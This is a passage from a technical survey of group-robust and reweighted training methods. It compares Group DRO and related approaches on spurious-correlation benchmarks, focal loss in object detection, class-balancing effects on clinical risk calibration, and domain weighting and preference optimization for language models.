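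ProME averages 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same group labels. The earlier scores come from published papers with different training procedures, which may explain part of the difference. The inferred groups are also rough. Waterbirds has 240 birds on unusual backgrounds, so even if all of them fell in the low-margin half, they would make up only 10% of it. Since ProME ends with the same kind of refit as DFR and uses the validation labels again to choose between networks, its final score doesn't show how much the inferred groups contribute.

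### How many group labels each method uses

The next table sorts the main methods by the group labels they use. The worst-group accuracies come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All | To choose hyperparameters | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| D3M | None | To choose deletions | 90.0% | 76.0% |
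| DFR | None | To fit the last layer and choose hyperparameters | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| GSR | None | To set weights and choose hyperparameters | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| SELF | None | To choose hyperparameters | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| JTT | None | To choose hyperparameters | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Learning from Failure | None | To choose hyperparameters | 77.2% | 70.2% |
| Auto-D3M | None | None | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| Class-balanced refit | None | None | 73.7% | 64.7% |
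| ERM | None | None | 46.9% | 65.9% |

Methods that use validation group labels to fit or select something other than hyperparameters do about as well as Group DRO. Methods that use these labels only to choose hyperparameters score several points lower, so tuning alone seems to leave some of the information in the labels unused. Auto-D3M is the exception, and its results come only from the paper that introduced it.

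Papers differ in whether they count group labels used to choose hyperparameters. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting* lists SELF as a method that needs no group labels, but LaBonte and colleagues chose SELF's hyperparameters with group labels for half of the validation set. They report that 1% of those labels works about as well. On Waterbirds, 1% is about six images, too few to measure accuracy on four groups, so SELF probably isn't very sensitive to its hyperparameters.

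The validation sets described as small also vary in size. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images, a quarter of the size of its training set, while CelebA has 19,867, about an eighth, and MultiNLI has 82,462 examples, or 40%. DFR keeps only a small part of the MultiNLI examples because it cuts every group to the size of the smallest. That group has 613 examples, so the balanced set for all six groups has 3,678.

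The amount of labeling work therefore depends mostly on how hard the rare examples are to find. Known class labels can reduce it. For example, an annotator looking for the 182 blond men in the CelebA validation set needs to check only the 3,056 blond faces, not all 19,867. But someone must first suspect that gender is the attribute to check.

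## Evidence from object detection, clinical prediction and language models

Most of the datasets discussed so far were created to study rare groups. People who build object detectors, clinical risk models and language models use the same methods for other reasons. They count it as a gain when a detector finds more objects, a risk model gives more reliable probabilities, or a language model has lower loss across many kinds of text.

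### Easy background in object detection

An object detector locates and classifies the objects in an image. A two-stage detector first picks out one or two thousand regions that probably contain an object, then trains its classifier on a sample with a fixed ratio, such as three background regions for each object. A one-stage detector skips the first step and classifies every candidate box, which is faster but can leave 1,000 background boxes for each box with an object. One-stage detectors were less accurate than two-stage detectors until 2017, when Lin and colleagues identified this imbalance as the main cause and introduced focal loss to deal with it.

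Suppose an image has 100,000 background boxes, for which the network gives the correct class a probability p of 0.99, and 100 object boxes, for which p is 0.5. Cross-entropy gives each box a gradient of size 1 − p at the classifier's output. The background gradients add up to 1,000 and the object gradients to 50, so 95% of the total comes from boxes the network already classifies well. With focal loss at γ = 2, the sums are about 0.3 and 30, and the background's share falls to 1%.

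Lin and colleagues tested focal loss on RetinaNet, a one-stage detector they built. They measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. With ordinary cross-entropy, training diverged at first. An untrained network gives every box a probability of one half of containing an object, so the loss on 100,000 background boxes starts at about 69,000. Setting the initial probability to 1% lowers that to about 1,000. With this change and no weighting, training was stable and reached 30.2 AP.

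They then varied γ and the class weight α, which multiplies the loss on object boxes while 1 − α multiplies the loss on background boxes.

| Loss | α | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.25 | 10.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 (equal weights) | 30.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.75 | 31.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 28.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 25.1 |
| Focal, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 32.9 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 0.25 | 33.7 |
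| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.25 | 34.0 |
| Focal, γ = 5 | 0.25 | 32.2 |

The best class weight scores only 0.9 points higher than equal weights. At a ratio of 1 to 1,000, full inverse-frequency weighting would set α to about 0.999, which scores 5 points lower than equal weights. Focal loss scores 2.9 points higher than the best weighted cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the best α gives background boxes three times the weight of object boxes. This is the reverse of the usual correction for a rare label, because focal loss has already removed most of the background's influence.

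Discarding the easy boxes worked less well than reducing their weight. Online hard example mining, which trains only on the boxes with the highest losses, reached at most 32.8 AP on a larger network, compared with 36.0 for focal loss. When Lin and colleagues examined a trained detector, raising γ barely changed how the loss was spread over object boxes, but it concentrated nearly all the background loss on a small fraction of the background boxes. The gain therefore comes from how the objective separates easy background boxes from hard ones, not from balancing the object and background classes.

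The complete RetinaNet scored 39.1 AP, against 36.8 for the best two-stage detector in the comparison. These detectors also differ in their networks and training, so the 2.9-point gain is a better measure of the loss function's effect.

These results are not evidence about distribution shift, because the training and test images both come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and both are mostly background. Training can safely reduce the weight of a patch of clear sky because the detector will still recognize clear sky in the test images. Under a spurious correlation, reducing the weight of easy examples helps only if the hard ones come mostly from the rare groups. Focal loss rarely helped in SubpopBench.

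Focal loss is still part of the standard account of object detection. *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026) presents RetinaNet and its focal loss as an answer to background imbalance, and describes a later detector for rotated objects that builds on RetinaNet. However, the survey's coverage of focal loss doesn't show how many new detectors use it.

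### Inflated risks in clinical prediction

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. Balancing the labels has very different effects on the model's discrimination (how well it ranks patients, measured by AUC) and its calibration (whether its probabilities are right).

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, predicted whether ovarian tumors were malignant from the patient's age and two features of the tumor. About 19% of the 2,695 training patients had a malignant tumor. The researchers fitted logistic regression to the original data and to three balanced versions. One used undersampling, one repeated random cases of the rarer label (oversampling), and one used SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones. AUC was 0.79 to 0.80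 for every version, but all three corrections made the predicted risks far too high.

Undersampling inflates predicted risk because it removes healthy patients but keeps all the ill ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, including 20 in a subgroup of 200, so the subgroup's risk is 10%. Balancing the data keeps all 100 ill patients and one in nine of the 900 healthy ones. The subgroup then has 20 ill and about 20 healthy patients, so a model trained on the balanced data learns a risk of 50%. Balancing multiplies each patient's predicted odds of disease by (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of patients with the disease. Here that factor is 9, which turns a risk of 5% into 32% and a risk of 30% into 79%.

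To undo this, divide the odds by the same factor:

corrected odds = predicted odds × π / (1 − π)

This is the prior correction behind logit adjustment. Often the simplest solution is to train on the original data and move the decision threshold. If the two models rank patients in the same order, a threshold of 50% on the balanced model selects about the same patients as a threshold of π on the original one. In the ovarian data, the original model detected 31% of malignant tumors at a threshold of 50% and classified 96% of benign ones correctly. Balancing the data or lowering the threshold to 19.2% raised the share of malignant tumors detected to 69–75% and reduced the share of benign tumors classified correctly to 74–78%.

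A threshold can also reflect the harms of wrong decisions. Treating everyone whose risk is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. This ratio no longer holds if the probabilities are inflated. By the formula above, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% in the balanced ovarian model has a real risk of about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that, at thresholds of 30% and above, using the balanced models was worse than treating nobody, once they counted the harm of unnecessary treatment.

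Their simulations varied the share of patients with the outcome, the number of predictors and the size of the training set. Balancing never raised the median AUC. They measured inflation by the calibration intercept, which is the amount to add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. If balancing only changes the label frequencies, the intercept should be −log((1 − π)/π), where π is the original frequency of the outcome. This gives −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60 for frequencies of 30%, 10% and 1%. The simulated medians were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, respectively. Refitting only the intercept on the original data removed nearly all of this error, but it can't correct predictions that are too extreme at both ends, which was a further problem with SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling.

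### Balancing in ten clinical datasets

A larger study confirms these results on real data and with more flexible models. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained published risk models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients in total. The median change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method.

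The next table compares the study's calibration intercepts with those that label frequencies alone would produce. AUC differs by at most 0.02 within each row.

| Outcome and model | Frequency | Expected after balancing | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
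| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | 0.20 | −3.51 | −1.36 |
| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 |

Undersampling inflates the predicted risks by about the expected amount in every row. Oversampling inflates them by about the expected amount in the first three rows, but by much less in the last two. A flexible model may fit the repeated cases closely without raising the predicted risk of other patients much. This would match the long training runs on images, in which undersampling kept its effect but resampling and reweighting lost theirs.

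The study's comparison for cardiovascular death, which affected about 3% of patients, provides little evidence about balancing, because the model trained on the original data was probably already trained with some form of class weighting. That model had a Brier score of 0.201 and an intercept of −3.30, whereas assigning every patient the average risk would give a Brier score of about 0.03.

Undersampling did improve discrimination in one dataset, raising the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million measurements in intensive care. The original forest's probabilities were much too extreme, so training on less data may have reduced overfitting. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when an outcome is rare, also fell from 0.22 to 0.19. A hospital that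 wanted only a ranking might still prefer the undersampled model, depending on how many patients it could follow up.

*Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, which concerns deaths after heart surgery, cites work in which an oversampling method that preserves variety among patients improved the detection of rare deaths and performance on external data. It also cites a study by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling raised apparent discrimination for some algorithms but often inflated the predicted risks.

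Loss of calibration can make a model's predictions worse than assigning every patient the same average risk. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, SMOTE worsened the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.076 to 0.130 on a dataset in which 11.4% of patients had the disease. Predicting 11.4% for everyone would have scored 0.10. Recalibration can repair much of this, though perhaps not all. Andersen and colleagues summarize simulations published in 2025 by Carriero and colleagues, in which standard recalibration did not fully correct models trained on balanced data.

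In most of these results, the model catches more rare cases because the threshold has moved. Prior correction can also directly handle one kind of shift, a change in how common a condition is. If a disease affects 10% of patients at one hospital and 5% at another, multiplying the predicted odds by 0.47 adapts the first hospital's model to the second, and a risk of 20% becomes 10.6%. This works if ill patients look alike at both hospitals and healthy patients do too. Training on balanced data instead prepares a model for a hospital where half the patients are ill. The ovarian study split a single dataset at random, so it can't show how well either approach works on a different kind of patient.

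### Domain weights for language models

A language model learns from a mixture of domains such as web pages, books and code, and its developers must decide how much of each to use. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) applied Group DRO to this decision, treating each domain as a group. They trained one small model in the usual way as a reference, then a second small model with Group DRO. They averaged the domain weights from the second run and used them to sample the training data for a model with 8 billion parameters, about 30 times larger. The two small runs added 8% to the compute needed to train the large model.

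DoReMi gives more weight to domains with higher excess loss, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's. Suppose the second model has a loss of 5.0 on random-looking strings and 1.5 on code, and the reference model has losses of 4.9 and 1.0. DoReMi would favor the code, because its excess loss is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the strings. Ordinary Group DRO and CVaR don't subtract a reference loss, so they would favor the strings, even though neither model can predict them.

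On The Pile, a collection with 22 domains, DoReMi raised average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks by 6.5 points and reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. It increased the share of one collection of web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of PubMed Central's biomedical papers from 11% to 0.5%. When the small models had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, most of the extra weight went to a different collection of web text. The baseline used The Pile's default weights, though, which its makers had chosen by rule of thumb. On a second dataset, where the baseline weighted all domains equally, the first round of DoReMi did no better than the baseline, but a second round matched weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

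Later comparisons with equal weights were less favorable. In *Aioli*, which introduces a method of the same name, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains. The table shows perplexity averaged over domains, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word).

| Domains | Equal weights | DoReMi, difference | Aioli, difference |
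|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, web pages | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Research papers, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Web pages, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven domains | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi beat equal weights in three of the six cases, by at most 0.4 points, and did much worse in two, even though it used two extra training runs. None of the other four existing methods beat equal weights in every case either. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to inaccurate assumptions about how training on one domain affects the loss on others. DoReMi uses only each domain's own excess loss, while Aioli estimates the effects between domains during training. The measure favors equal weights to some extent, because it averages over domains, while DoReMi is designed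 to protect the worst one.

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) compared nine mixtures at six levels of compute, with models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. Every mixture got the same compute for its final model. UniMax performed best of the nine. It makes the domain weights as equal as possible without repeating any domain more than a set number of times. Suppose three domains hold 1,000, 50 and 4 billion tokens, and the training budget is 90 billion. Sampling in proportion to size would take about 85, 4 and 0.3 billion tokens. Equal weights would take 30 billion from each and go through the smallest domain 7.5 times. UniMax with a limit of one pass would take 43, 43 and 4 billion.

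Nearly equal mixtures did well and nearly proportional ones did badly when data were plentiful, but the order reversed when data were scarce, because equal weights then repeat small domains too often. UniMax did best in both settings. At the largest scale with plentiful data, DoReMi did worse than a hand-chosen mixture on reasoning, mathematics, code and general knowledge with each of three sets of starting weights.

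Online Data Mixing, another learned method, provides an accidental test of equal weights because its published formula drifts toward them during training, while its public code does not. Held and colleagues tried both, and at the same scale the published formula did better on all five kinds of task. They still improved on UniMax by training a small model on each dataset, measuring how much that dataset helped on the kinds of task they cared about, and using the results to adjust the mixture. That gain comes from information about the intended use, much as labeled validation data helps a classifier.

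Two papers from 2026 are more favorable to learned mixtures. In *DataFlex*, DoReMi lowered the perplexity of a 3-billion-parameter model by about 5% compared with training on the data's natural proportions. It also raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.45 points, but this gain means little because the baseline scored 25.17% and guessing among the four options gives 25%. The comparison with natural proportions also doesn't show whether DoReMi would beat equal weights. *Olmix* reports an 11.6% improvement on downstream tasks over training without mixing, but also finds that many design choices in existing methods lack justification or consensus.

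*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) notes that noisy domain losses can make DoReMi's learned weights swing widely when the small model sees the data only once.

The evidence for DoReMi's worst-case objective is therefore weak. Much of the benefit seems to come from dividing the data into domains and keeping the largest from dominating, since UniMax does both without using the loss. The choice of domains may also matter. *Topic Over Source* (2025) argues for grouping text by topic instead of by source, which allows finer control over the mixture.

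### Group-robust preference training and difficulty

After pretraining, developers often train a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If most choices come from one group, the average loss mostly reflects that group's preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adapts Group DRO to this problem by putting more weight on groups with higher preference loss.

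Suppose 90% of the choices come from group A, whose members prefer a short answer 80% of the time, and 10% come from group B, whose members prefer a long answer 80% of the time. Ordinary training produces a model that predicts a preference for the short answer with probability 0.74. The average loss is 0.51 for group A and 1.14 for group B. Worst-case training moves the probability to 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. Fixed equal weights for the two groups give the same result, so the improvement for group B comes from the grouping, not the worst-case objective. The model now gives both answers equal probability, which doesn't serve either group well. If each user's group were included as an input, the model could predict 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B, and both losses would be 0.50.

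*RLHF* (2025), a survey of training from human feedback, reports that a group-robust version of DPO narrowed the loss gap between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% compared with ordinary DPO, with no change in the average win rate. The figure is secondhand. A comparison with fixed equal weights would show whether the adaptive weights improved the result.

Robust preference training can also mean guarding against errors in rankings, such as those from inconsistent annotators or near-ties. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) does this when training on ranked lists of responses. The method largely preserves performance when the rankings are clean and improves it when they are noisy. It doesn't divide people into groups, so these results don't show whether it protects a minority's preferences.

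Some training methods for language models implicitly weight prompts by difficulty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight answers, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer is right, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so the absolute weights add up to 5.3. If four are right, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong answer gets −1, for a total of 8. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero. Prompts of medium difficulty therefore count most, and unlike CVaR, GRPO gives no weight to prompts that the model always fails. Testing whether this weighting improves the trained model would require a comparison with equally weighted prompts.

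*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies dividing by a shared standard deviation as a structural limitation of GRPO when preferences vary between users, and proposes a modification intended to treat users more equitably.
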